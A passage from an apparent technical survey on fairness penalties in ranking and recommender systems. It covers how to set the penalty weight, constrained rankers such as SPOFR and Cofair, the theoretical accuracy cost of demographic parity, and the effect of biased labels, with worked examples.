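| Engineering students | from public schools | 35% | 100,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Law students | women | 44% | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| Law students | Black students | 6% | 1,000,000 | 50,000,000 |

For the law students, the large penalty weight for race is 1,000 times the one for gender, although the students and the loss are the same.

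For the W3C lists of 200 people, the listwise loss is about 5.3 for a ranker that gives everyone the same score. If the 21 women had almost no chance of first place, the squared exposure gap would be $(1/179)^2$, or about 0.00003. The ratio of the loss to the squared gap is then about 170,000, close to the large weight in the table. For the female engineering students, the same calculation gives at least 1.9 million, 38 times the large weight for that dataset, so Zehlike and colleagues seem to have moved far from the starting ratio there.

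A more basic problem with matching scales is that much of a listwise loss remains no matter how well the model ranks, so the developer can't tell from its size how quickly it will rise as the gap closes. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks a systematic way to set the weight.

### Training at several weights

Most developers choose the penalty weight by grid search. They train one model at each of several weights, measure accuracy and the gap on held-out data, plot the trade-off curve and pick a point on it. One rule for picking the point is to set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy and take the model with the smallest gap within that limit. Another is to set the largest acceptable gap and take the most accurate model that meets it.

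*FACTER* (2025) gives enough figures to compare rules for choosing the penalty weight. It describes a recommender built on a large language model, with a penalty meant to make recommendations similar for similar users from different groups. A violation is a recommendation that differs too much between such users.

| Weight | Violations, MovieLens | NDCG, MovieLens | Violations, Amazon | NDCG, Amazon |
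|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.446 | 41 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.445 | 25 | 0.339 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.431 | 21 | 0.341 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.419 | 17 | 0.335 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.395 | 12 | 0.312 |

The researchers chose a penalty weight of 0.7 because violations on MovieLens stop falling there and accuracy is still decent. A developer willing to lose at most 1% of the best NDCG would choose 0.3 on MovieLens and 0.5 on Amazon. With a 5% limit, the choices would be 0.5 and 0.7. All of these choices are defensible, so the weight depends as much on the rule used to select it as on the measured trade-off between accuracy and violations.

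Some papers describe the rule for choosing the weight only vaguely. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) trained classifiers five times at each weight and selected "the best balance" between disparity and three measures of performance. Two people following that description could choose different models from the same results.

A grid search also relies on a larger weight giving a smaller gap, which isn't always the case. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) reports on a recommender trained against adversaries at weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The smallest weight gave the best accuracy and the best parity. At 0.1, training became unstable and both got worse. Since the best weight was the smallest tested, an even smaller one might have done better.

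Kotary, Fioretto and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End Learning for Fair Ranking Systems*, found a similar problem with neural versions of DELTR and of FULTR, another ranker with an exposure penalty. They trained each at many weights, with three random starting points per weight, and larger weights did not consistently produce smaller gaps. They add that the search grows exponentially with the number of protected groups. With three groups, a separate weight for each and five values to try per weight, a developer would have to train 125 models.

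### How noise affects the choice

Even a smooth trade-off curve looks uneven when the test set is small. Suppose a developer allows a gap of 0.02 and tests on 1,000 people, 200 of them protected, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. The standard error of the measured gap is

$$0.25\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{800}} \approx 0.02 .$$

A model with no true gap would then fail the test about 31% of the time, and a model with a true gap of 0.04 would pass about 15% of the time.

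Testing several models adds a selection effect, because a developer who takes the most accurate model that passes will tend to pick one whose gap came out low by luck. All the models score the same people, so their chance errors are similar. This makes the models' order along the curve more reliable than the exact gap of any one model.

A fresh test set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's gap. A stricter approach is to accept a model only if its measured gap plus 1.64 standard errors is within the limit. No model could meet that condition here, because 1.64 standard errors already come to 0.03. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take about 16,000 people.

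Results also vary with how the data are split. On MovieLens, Yao and Huang's penalised gap averaged 0.010 over five random splits, with a spread of 0.0015. Under a limit of 0.010, the model would probably have passed on some splits and failed on others.

### Fixing the permitted gap instead

The developer can also fix the permitted gap and let training find the weight. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while it meets the limit with room to spare. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026), which concerns gender bias in recognising emotions from speech, gives the rule

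$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\ \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat\delta - \varepsilon))\big).$$

Here $\hat\delta$ is the size of the gap on a development set, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap, $\eta$ sets the size of each step, and $\lambda_{\max}$ caps the weight.

In the earlier example of a hundred candidates, 20 of them protected, the gap without a penalty is 0.2. Let the permitted gap be 0.05 and $\eta$ be 10, and suppose that training with the squared penalty finishes before each update. The first update raises λ from 0 to 1.5, which cuts the gap to 0.029. That is below the limit, so the next two updates lower λ to 1.29 and then 1.11. λ eventually settles at 0.75, where the gap is exactly 0.05. In practice the updates happen during training, so each one uses the gap of a model that is still changing, and λ may swing back and forth if $\eta$ is too large.

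A constraint doesn't necessarily produce a better model than a fixed weight. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) includes a lemma, due to Menon and Williamson, that a classification problem with a demographic-parity constraint is equivalent to one with a penalty at a suitable weight. The advantage of a constraint is that the developer chooses a number with a clear meaning, such as a gap of 0.05, and doesn't have to try a grid of weights. The equivalence doesn't hold in general for neural rankers, but the update rule can still be used with them.

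The rule can raise λ to its cap even when the true gap is already zero. This can happen if the limit is smaller than the noise on the development set, because the measured gap is never negative. λ also climbs to its cap if the model can't reach the limit. Because the development set influences training, the developer needs other data to check the result.

### Squared and absolute penalties

Unlike the squared penalty, a penalty on the absolute deviation can reach exact parity at a finite weight. If squared error is the loss and the group averages can move freely, the gap that remains under the absolute penalty is

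$$\delta = \max\left(0,\ d - \frac{\lambda}{2\pi}\right),$$

where $d$ is the gap without a penalty and $\pi$ the protected group's share. The table shows both penalties for the hundred candidates.

| Weight | Gap left by squared penalty | Gap left by absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.04 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| 0.08 | 0.152 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0 |

At a given weight, the squared penalty reduces any gap by the same proportion, while the absolute penalty reduces it by the same amount. With λ = 0.04, for example, the absolute penalty reduces a gap of 0.2 to 0.1 and removes a gap of 0.1. The absolute penalty suits a developer who wants exact parity, though a small error in its weight matters more than with the squared penalty.

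Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, prove a similar result for an institution that selects people and is penalised for unequal selection rates. They assume that the institution knows everyone's expected value and finds the best policy exactly. Full parity then requires λ times the penalty's slope at zero disparity to be at least a threshold that depends on the population. A squared penalty has zero slope at that point, so no finite weight λ is enough.

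They also show that a weak penalty may change nothing. Suppose men and women each make up half of the applicants, and the institution can reduce the disparity with the least loss by rejecting men it values at 0.1 each. It then loses at least 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 per unit of disparity removed, so an absolute penalty with a weight below 0.05 has no effect. For a squared penalty, the threshold is 0.05 divided by twice the current disparity. This is 0.125 at a disparity of 0.2 and higher for smaller disparities. Squared error has no such threshold because small departures from its minimum barely increase it.

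Absolute penalties are harder to train with because they have a kink at zero. Yao and Huang's smoothing removes the kink but also loses exact parity, because it squares small gaps again.

Montaseri and Gohari suggest another version of the penalty, which is zero up to a tolerated disparity and rises at a constant rate above it. Applied to the hundred candidates with a tolerated gap of 0.05, it leaves a gap of exactly 0.05 at any weight from 0.06 upwards. The developer therefore has to make the weight large enough but doesn't need to tune it precisely.

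The same contrast appears when the limit covers whole score distributions. Wang and colleagues compare two groups' scores at each percentile and derive the predictions with the lowest squared error under three kinds of limit. Suppose the percentile gaps are 0.30 in the top third of each group, 0.10 in the middle third and 0.02 in the bottom third. Limiting the average absolute gap to 0.08 reduces each gap by 0.08, or to zero if it is smaller than that, leaving 0.22, 0.02 and 0. A limit on the root-mean-square gap shrinks all three by the same factor. Limiting the largest gap to 0.08 leaves 0.08, 0.08 and 0.02. A developer worried about the top of a list would prefer the limit on the largest gap, since the limit on the average leaves most of the gap there.

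### Rankers with the limit built in

Kotary and colleagues build the permitted gap into the ranker. Their system, SPOFR, limits the difference between each group's average exposure and that of the whole list. A neural network predicts how relevant each item is. A linear program, much like the one Singh and Joachims used for re-ranking, then finds the ranking probabilities that maximise predicted DCG while keeping every group within the limit.

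Training the network through the linear program is hard because the program's solution stays the same under small changes in the predictions and then jumps. SPOFR measures how much true DCG is lost by ranking with the predictions instead of using the best ranking allowed under the limit, and replaces this loss with a smoother upper bound. The gradient of the bound is the difference between two solutions of the linear program, one for the true relevances and one for a combination of true and predicted relevances.

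For each query, the limit holds on average over the random rankings shown. A penalty averaged over queries doesn't guarantee this, because opposite gaps can cancel. But SPOFR needs everyone's group membership whenever it ranks, and it must solve a linear program for every query. The program has one variable for each pair of item and position, so a list of 20 needs 400 variables and a list of 100 needs 10,000.

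Dinh, Kotary and Fioretto (2024), in *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages*, reduce this cost with a system called SOFaiR. It replaces the hard limit with an ordered weighted average, which sorts the groups by exposure and gives the largest weight to the group with the least. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, exposures of 0.4 and 0.6 average 0.47, while two exposures of 0.5 average 0.5. Moving exposure to the worse-off group therefore raises the average. SOFaiR maximises

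$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{DCG} + \lambda\,\text{OWA},$$

where OWA is the ordered weighted average of the groups' exposures. Without the hard limit, each step of the optimisation requires little more than sorting the items. Dinh and colleagues used 100 steps per query in training and 500 when ranking new lists.

In tests on web-search lists of 20 to 100 documents, SOFaiR was more than ten times as fast as SPOFR on the longest lists. DELTR and FULTR were also fast, because they need only one pass through the network, but they left larger exposure gaps. In exchange for SOFaiR's speed, the developer again has to set λ, here a number between 0 and 1, and find out by trial which gap it produces.

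Dinh and colleagues also report that SPOFR found no solution at most fairness levels when there were more than two groups, although Kotary and colleagues had published results for up to seven groups. Equal exposure is always possible in principle, because a completely random order gives every group on the list the same average exposure. The failures may come from lists that contain nobody from one of the groups, or from the software.

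### Choosing the level after training

Changing the fairness setting usually means retraining the model with all these methods except SOFaiR and SPOFR's re-ranking step. Even with those exceptions, the developer trains the network for a chosen setting. In *Post-Training Fairness Control*, Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026) propose Cofair, a recommender that learns five fairness levels in one training run and lets the operator switch between them afterwards.

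Cofair starts from the vector that an ordinary recommender has learned for each user. A shared layer extracts information useful at every fairness level, and five small networks called adapters each adjust for one level. Combining the shared layer's output with an adapter's output gives the user a different vector, and therefore different recommendations, at each level.

Training combines a pairwise ranking loss with an adversary that predicts the user's gender from the vector. A third term adds a penalty whenever a user's gender becomes easier to predict at a stricter fairness level. Chen and colleagues present this as a guarantee that fairness never gets worse for anyone, but training balances the term against the others, so it discourages that outcome without ruling it out.

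Each level has its own weight, which Cofair computes from the level below:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\left[1 - \frac{L_t - L_{t+1}}{L_t}\right] = \lambda_t + \eta\,\frac{L_{t+1}}{L_t},$$

where $L_t$ is the adversarial fairness loss at level $t$. The two losses have the same sign, so the weight rises from each level to the next. The paper's explanation doesn't match the formula, because it describes the weight as decreasing when fairness has not improved enough.

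Chen and colleagues tested Cofair on MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 users, and on a sample of the music data set Lastfm-360K with 48,386 users, comparing recommendations for women and men. They added Cofair to a matrix factorisation model and to LightGCN, a neural recommender that passes information between linked users and items. They compared its trade-off curves with those of four other fair recommenders, which they had to retrain for every point on a curve. Cofair had the best curve in 15 of 16 comparisons.

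The table shows one experiment's results at each penalty weight. The parity gap measures how unevenly the top ten items are distributed between women and men, so it reflects the ranked lists and not just average scores.

| Level | NDCG, top 10 | Parity gap, top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2015 | 0.2707 |
| 2 | 0.1996 | 0.2508 |
| 3 | 0.1980 | 0.2329 |
| 4 | 0.1987 | 0.2017 |
| 5 | 0.1913 | 0.1891 |

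Moving from level 1 to level 4 cuts the gap by 25% and NDCG by 1.4%. Moving from level 4 to level 5 cuts the gap by another 6% but lowers NDCG by a further 3.7%, so an operator with these figures might well stop at level 4.

Cofair usually saves time as well. Multiplying the reported time per epoch (one pass through the training data) by the number of epochs gives 36 seconds for Cofair with matrix factorisation on MovieLens, against 135 seconds for the fastest alternative. However, Cofair was slower than one alternative, AFRL, with LightGCN on the music data, taking 989 seconds against 623.

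The levels are only labels, so the operator still has to measure the gap each one produces. Developers also have to tune the starting weight, the step size $\eta$ and the weight of the third term before training, and adding a sixth level afterwards requires more training.

*FAIDER* (Wu and He, 2026) adjusts the weight, λ, while the system is in use. Its recommender is a large language model that builds a list one item at a time. At each position, the model proposes several items, and the system picks the one with the highest log-probability minus λ times a disparity. The disparity is the largest difference in meaning between the list so far and reference items for similar users in other groups.

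After each complete list, λ rises by $\eta(1-\alpha)$ if the disparity is above a fixed threshold and otherwise falls by $\eta\alpha$, but never below zero. With a target rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the rises and falls balance when one list in ten exceeds the threshold. Wu and He prove that any excess over the target rate shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of lists, provided the model keeps proposing items that make it possible to meet the threshold. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, but someone still has to choose the threshold and the target rate.

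### Who should decide

No method here determines from the data how much accuracy an organisation should give up. Shi and colleagues state that their theory does not select a penalty, and Zehlike and colleagues say that the right trade-off depends on the application. A job site can use a trade-off curve to find, for example, that halving the exposure gap lowers NDCG by 1%. Whether to accept that loss depends on what employers lose from a slightly worse list, what women gain from being seen more often, and how much the site trusts the labels used to measure accuracy.

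The people who answer for those consequences should choose the weight, with advice from lawyers and from the applicants and employers it affects. Developers can supply the curve and its margins of error. It helps to agree on a limit before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick whichever point seems to lose the least accuracy. The limit should be in units that an outsider can check, such as a gap in exposure or a drop in NDCG, because someone who doesn't know the loss function can't interpret a value of λ.

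A regulator could instead set λ and leave the institution to decide how far to change its selection policy. Montaseri and Gohari interpret the penalty as a government fine, which makes λ the price the institution pays for disparity. They also identify cases where such a penalty stops the groups' qualifications from converging as they otherwise would, so a regulator would have to keep monitoring its effects.

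Any chosen weight needs regular review because its effect on accuracy can change with the data. In Shi and colleagues' linear models of American wages, the same weight raised the prediction error by 8.40% on data from 1980 but by only 1.25% on data from 2011–2015.

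## Why parity costs accuracy and when it does not

Accuracy and parity conflict when groups differ in the outcome a model predicts. A model that predicts such an outcome perfectly violates parity, so a model that satisfies parity must make mistakes, however much data it has. Theory gives a lower bound on these mistakes for yes/no decisions and an exact value for the increase in squared error. Both results assume the labels are correct, which they may not be.

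### The bound from base rates

A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive label. Suppose 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants are suitable for a job. A perfect model invites 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Under parity it must invite the same share of both, and Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove how much error this causes. If $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the base rates and $e_0$ and $e_1$ the shares of wrong decisions in each group, then

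$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |b_0 - b_1| .$$

The proof is short. In any group, the share invited can differ from the share suitable only if some decisions are wrong, so the difference is at most the error rate. Under parity both groups have the same invitation rate $q$, and therefore

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |b_0 - q| + |b_1 - q| \ge |b_0 - b_1| .$$

Here the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The company can choose how to divide the errors between the groups. Inviting half of each group puts all the errors among the women, inviting 30% of each puts them all among the men, and inviting 40% of each gives both groups an error rate of 10%.

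The bound gives both groups' error rates equal weight, whatever the size of each group. If women are 10% of applicants, inviting half of each group gives an overall error rate of only 2%, although the rate for women is 20%. Inviting 30% of each group gives an overall error rate of 18%. Training for overall accuracy therefore tends to put the errors in the smaller group, where they have little effect on the overall rate.

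The theorem sets a minimum for the total error, not for the error that parity adds. If a model without parity already gets 15% of decisions wrong in each of two groups, its error rates add up to 30 points. This is already above the minimum, so we can't tell from the theorem whether parity would make the model worse.

The proof uses only averages, so the bound also applies to scores under mean parity when error is measured as the average absolute difference between score and label. It holds for both linear models and neural networks. If the group averages still differ by $\varepsilon$, the bound falls by $\varepsilon$.

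When base rates differ, some loss of ranking accuracy is unavoidable under distributional parity, but not under mean parity. Suppose two of three men and one of three women are suitable. A ranker could give the suitable woman a score of 2, the suitable men 1, the unsuitable women −1 and the unsuitable man −2. Both groups average zero, and every suitable person ranks above every unsuitable one, so NDCG is 1. Distributional parity rules out such a ranking, because a cut-off that separates suitable from unsuitable people passes two thirds of the men and one third of the women.

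### The price of equal score distributions

For squared error, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, independently derived the exact price of distributional parity. With two groups, it comes to

$$\pi(1-\pi)\int_0^1 \big(Q_1(t)-Q_0(t)\big)^2\,dt ,$$

where $\pi$ is the protected group's share, $Q_1(t)$ is the score at percentile $t$ of that group, and $Q_0(t)$ is the score at the same percentile of everyone else. Both come from the best possible predictor without parity. The integral is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest average squared movement that turns one distribution into the other.

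The formula applies the earlier group-average calculation at every percentile. Chzhen and colleagues illustrate it with salaries. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of candidates, and the predicted salary at the 70th percentile is $40,000 in the minority and $50,000 in the majority. The best fair prediction for candidates at that percentile in either group is the weighted average, 0.2 × 40,000 + 0.8 × 50,000 = $48,000. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, and the average predicted salary over all candidates stays the same.

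When both groups' scores follow normal distributions with means $\mu_g$ and standard deviations $\sigma_g$, the price is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\big[(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_0)^2\big].$$

Mean parity introduces only the first part of the added error, because adding a separate constant to each group's scores equalises the averages without changing the spread within each group. The table gives the added mean squared error when 20% of candidates are in the protected group.

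| Difference in averages | Difference in standard deviations | Mean parity | Distributional parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0064 | 0.0080 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0016 |

In the second row, the accuracy loss is 25% larger under distributional parity than under mean parity. This is a modest increase, given that the model must also correct unequal spread, which can determine who reaches the top of a list. The increase is larger when the groups differ mainly in spread.

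*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) expresses the lowest possible error under parity as the ordinary prediction error plus the error added by requiring parity. More data can bring a model closer to the best predictor, but it doesn't reduce this added error. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, prove that any method that guarantees a given level of parity with high probability must accept at least the added error corresponding to that level.

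They also calculate the accuracy loss from partial parity. Halving their measure of unfairness causes about 8.5% of the loss that full parity would. Because their measure is a squared distance, halving it shrinks the score gaps by only 29%. Halving the gaps themselves causes 25% of the full loss, consistent with the earlier rule for group averages.

A developer may want the majority's predictions to change more than the minority's, and Chzhen and Schreuder allow for other weights on the groups. Weighting each group inversely to its size would give both candidates in the salary example $42,000. At that percentile, this adds more than three times as much squared error as the $48,000 solution, because the larger group's predictions now change most. It also lowers average pay.

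All these results assume that the model knows each person's group when it makes a prediction. If it doesn't, fewer predictors are available, so the lowest error under parity is usually higher and never lower. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) derives the best predictors for both situations under a parity penalty. A squared Wasserstein penalty moves the whole population's predictions part of the way towards parity, while a penalty on total variation, another distance between distributions, enforces parity for only some people.

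### Other losses, and parity only at the top

Many rankers use losses other than squared error. In *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (January 2026) extended the theory to a broad class of pointwise losses, including cross-entropy and the Huber loss, which is less sensitive to outliers than squared error. They prove that, for every loss in this class, the best fair predictor converts each person's score to a percentile within that person's group, then converts percentiles back into scores using the same non-decreasing curve for both groups.

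For item-side groups, changing the loss changes the curve, but the order stays the same as long as the curve keeps rising. Exact distributional parity then means ranking people by their percentile within their own group. The theorem doesn't cover pairwise or listwise losses, which compare several items at once.

For cross-entropy, the curve is again the weighted average of the two groups' scores at each percentile, but the added loss depends on how high the scores are as well as on the gap between them. Suppose two groups of equal size have predicted probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 at some percentile. Replacing both with 0.4 adds 0.021 to the loss there. Replacing 0.01 and 0.21 with 0.11 adds 0.062, about three times as much for the same gap. Click probabilities are often very low, so parity may increase the loss of a recommender trained on clicks by more than one would expect from the gap alone.

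To estimate the predictor, Feng and colleagues fit a separate model to each group, convert its predictions to percentiles and then fit the common curve. They prove that the estimate converges to the best fair predictor as the data grow. They tested the method on quantile, Poisson and robust regression, but not on neural rankers. In one simulation with two equal-sized groups, membership in one group raised the outcome by either 1 or 5 points, and the loss of accuracy from parity was much more visible at 5. Under squared error, parity would raise the mean squared error by 0.25 in the first case and 6.25 in the second, against a noise variance of about 94. They used the Huber loss, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why a real loss of accuracy can be hard to see when outcomes are noisy.

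A hospital that monitors only high-risk patients, or an employer who interviews only the strongest applicants, may not need parity among low scores. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) requires equal distributions only above a threshold. In the April 2026 version, the developer can fix the share of each group that falls below the threshold. People above that percentile of their group get the weighted average score, as under full parity, or the threshold if that is higher. Everyone else keeps their own score, capped at the threshold.

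Le Nhat and colleagues prove that the expected disparity above the threshold shrinks with the square root of the number of people used for calibration. This holds for any data and any base model, and the calibration data need no labels. The method can also choose the share below the threshold that adds the least error. Its best possible error is then never higher than under full parity. If the developer fixes the share instead, a poor choice can make the best possible error higher than under full parity.

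Limiting parity to the top third reduces the added error by an amount that depends on where the groups differ. In the earlier example, the percentile gaps are 0.30 in the top third of each group, 0.10 in the middle and 0.02 at the bottom, and 20% of people are in the protected group. Full parity adds 0.0054 to the mean squared error. Parity in the top third alone adds 0.0048 if no lower score has to move, only about 10% less. Capping the largest gap at 0.08, with the limit that Wang and colleagues analyse, adds 0.0026. If the large gap were at the bottom instead, parity in the top third would add almost no error.

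Le Nhat and colleagues used random forests to predict law students' grades, crime rates in American communities and Californian house values. In all three cases, lowering the threshold reduced the overall disparity and moved the error from the unconstrained level towards the full-parity level. In a ranking, the method can give several people exactly the threshold score, which leaves their order undecided.

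### When the model creates the gap

The formula for the accuracy loss assumes that the model starts as the best possible predictor. A trained model may show a larger gap between groups than the outcomes do, and reducing the excess improves accuracy. In one case from DELTR's test on law students, an ordinary ranker turned a slight difference between women's and men's results into a large difference in exposure.

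Let $d_y$ be the true gap in outcomes and $\delta$ the gap in the model's scores. If the overall average is right, the errors in the two group averages contribute

$$\pi(1-\pi)(\delta-d_y)^2$$

to the mean squared error. Suppose the outcomes differ by 0.05, the scores by 0.2, and the protected share is 20%. The contribution is then 0.0036. Full parity cuts it to 0.0004, and a penalty that leaves a gap of 0.05 removes it entirely. Full parity therefore improves accuracy if the true gap is less than half the gap in the scores, although partial parity does better still unless the true gap is zero.

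A penalty can also help by regularising the model, which stops it from fitting noise, but this benefit is usually tiny for a penalty on averages. If the groups truly have the same average and the model estimates a separate constant for each, forcing the constants to be equal reduces the expected squared error by $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $N$ is the number of training examples. With 2,000 examples, that is 0.05% of the noise variance. A larger gain must come from something else, such as the shrinking of all scores or the penalty's effect on parameters that both groups share.

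Yao and Huang tested several penalties with matrix factorisation on their simulated course ratings. The squared error on unseen ratings was 0.317 without a penalty and almost the same, 0.324, with the parity penalty. A penalty on value unfairness, which compares how far the model over- or underestimates each group's average rating of each course, reduced the error to 0.130. The value-unfairness penalty uses the actual ratings, so it can correct the model's mistakes, while the parity penalty pulls the groups' average predictions together whether or not the difference between them is real.

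On MovieLens, the error was 0.887 with and without the parity penalty. The theory predicts this, since closing a gap of 0.036 should add at most 0.0003 to the error, far less than the variation between random splits of the data.

### When the labels are biased

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Now suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are suitable, but the recruiter wrongly marks 20 of the suitable women as unsuitable. The table compares three ways of choosing whom to interview, all of which invite the 50 suitable men and the 30 women the recruiter marked as suitable.

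| Women invited | Errors against the recruiter's labels | Errors against true suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 30 approved | 0 | 20 |
| The 20 overlooked women as well | 20 | 0 |
| 20 others at random as well | 20 | about 29 |

The second and third choices both satisfy parity and appear to lower accuracy by 10 percentage points. However, one raises true accuracy from 90% to 100%, while the other lowers it to about 86%. Parity improves true accuracy here only if more than half of the extra women invited are suitable. That is likely if the recruiter overlooked women at random, because the overlooked women then resemble the approved ones and the model scores them highly. If the recruiter marked down every woman with a career break, the model will have learned to do the same, and parity may add unsuitable women.

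Researchers can test this only when they have a second, better set of labels. *ABCFair* (2024) reports such a test on school performance data with both biased and unbiased labels. As fairness increased, classifiers trained on the biased labels lost accuracy against those labels but gained accuracy against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so choosing a method by its measured trade-off could lead to the wrong choice. *How to be fair?* (2024) recounts a similar result from Wick and colleagues, who added bias to data themselves and found that accuracy and fairness rose together when they scored the models on fair data.

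A true gain isn't guaranteed, however. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) reports a synthetic test in which a fair decision model had lower utility than an unfair one when measured with biased labels, but about the same true utility. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proves that there are always ideal distributions of the data for which the fairest classifier is also the most accurate. This shows that fairness and accuracy need not conflict, but not whether real applicants follow such a distribution.

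Parity isn't always the best correction for biased data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses classifiers trained on data in which some of one group's positive labels have become negative. It considers equal opportunity, which requires a model to accept the same share of each group's positively labelled members. Under certain conditions, the classifier that is most accurate on the biased data while meeting this requirement is also the most accurate on the correct labels. The paper finds demographic parity inadequate for recovering that classifier. Parity fixes how many women the company invites relative to men, which is right only if women and men are equally suitable.

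Biased labels also distort some measures of fairness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes an experiment on photographs of faces in which the researchers corrupted one group's labels. As they raised the corruption from 50% to 75%, the measured gap in accuracy between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. Biased labels don't distort the measurement of a demographic-parity gap, because it depends only on the model's outputs. A developer with doubtful labels can therefore measure parity reliably if the people in the data are representative, but can't measure how much accuracy is lost by enforcing it.

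*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) takes the argument furthest, claiming that when labels record past unfairness, a trade-off curve only sets fairness against unfairness. This is too strong for labels that mix bias with real information, as most hiring records probably do. Even then, a fall in measured accuracy is a poor guide to the true loss. In the table, the same measured loss corresponds to a true gain in one case and a smaller true loss in the other.

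### Is parity the right target?

Yao and Huang argue that parity is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to the protected attribute, and that it may otherwise seriously damage recommendations. In their film data, preferences differ by gender. Women gave musicals an average of 3.79 stars and men 3.58, and women rated about 55 romances each, compared with 37 for men. In their simulation of course ratings, the parity penalty increased value unfairness from 0.649 to 0.697.

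*Model-Based Approaches for Independence-Enhanced Recommendation* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2016) had already given three reasons for parity that don't require the groups to be alike: the law, fair treatment of providers and the exclusion of unwanted information. The same reasons applied to their 2013 film recommender. One example is matching employers with job applicants without regard to gender or race.

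If an employer is ranking applicants for a lorry-driving job and fewer of the women have the necessary licence, the gap in suitability is real, and parity will lead to interviews with people who can't yet do the job. The employer might accept that for a training scheme, but then holding a licence is the wrong label. If the gap comes from recruiters' opinions, the objection to parity is much weaker, because those opinions aren't the applicants' preferences and may be a poor measure of who can do the work.

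The objection is stronger when the applicants receive the recommendations. If Anna avoids jobs with long commutes, her clicks reflect a preference, and a recommender that ignores them serves her badly. But if the site has never shown her a manager's job, we can infer little about what she wants from the absence of clicks on such jobs. Yao and Huang's argument is strongest when the person who receives the list also supplied the labels and had a fair chance to see the alternatives, which is often the case for films but seldom for hiring.

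Neither side's argument applies well to a penalty on average scores. If the penalty only adds a constant to Anna's scores, her list stays in the same order, so the penalty neither harms nor protects her. The damage that Yao and Huang fear occurs only if a penalty compares women's and men's scores job by job or happens to reorder the list.

The method that loses the least accuracy in reaching distributional parity uses each person's group when it scores them, so it can give a man and a woman with identical applications different scores. An employer who wants parity because the law forbids decisions based on sex may be unable to use that method. A model that doesn't see sex when it scores applicants usually has to give up more accuracy to reach the same parity.

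## Measured accuracy costs when scores and ratings are predicted

For linear models, theory predicts the accuracy cost of a group-mean penalty precisely enough to check against published figures. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) gives the smallest possible rise in mean squared error when a linear model closes a fraction $f$ of the gap $d$ between two groups' average predictions:

$$\text{added error} = f^2\,\frac{\pi(1-\pi)\,d^2}{R^2}.$$

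Here $\pi$ is one group's share of the population, and $R^2$ is the fraction of the variation in group membership that the features explain. If group membership is itself a feature, $R^2$ is 1 and the loss of accuracy is at its minimum. The factor $f^2$ comes from the quadratic rule explained earlier.

### Wages in linear models

Shi and colleagues used linear regression to predict the logarithm of American hourly wages from census and survey records in the IPUMS collection, with separate models for each of six periods between 1980 and 2015. The data cover White employees aged 18 to 65 who worked at least 30 hours a week, and the features include gender, education, age band and region. One set of models penalised differences in average predicted wage between women and men, and another did so between four age groups. The table gives averages over the six periods, weighted by sample size. The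 gap is the highest group average minus the lowest.

| Groups | Weight | Gap closed | Gap closed in theory, equal-sized groups | Rise in squared error | Rise implied for full parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 4 | 66.1% | 66.7% | 2.75% | 6.3% |
| Women and men | 20 | 90.7% | 90.9% | 5.18% | 6.3% |
| Four age groups | 4 | 47.5% | 50.0% | 2.85% | 12.6% |
| Four age groups | 20 | 81.7% | 83.3% | 8.28% | 12.4% |

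The last column divides each measured rise by $f^2$. If the rule holds, both weights should give the same estimated rise at full parity. The two estimates match for gender and differ by less than 2% for age. The rule is exact only for a single gap between two groups, so a small discrepancy with four groups is unsurprising.

The penalty weight also has the effect that theory predicts. Under squared-share weighting, with $K$ groups of equal size and group membership among the features, a penalty weight of $\lambda$ should leave $1/(1+\lambda/K)$ of each gap. The same weight therefore closes a smaller fraction of the age gap than of the gender gap, because there are four age groups and only two gender groups.

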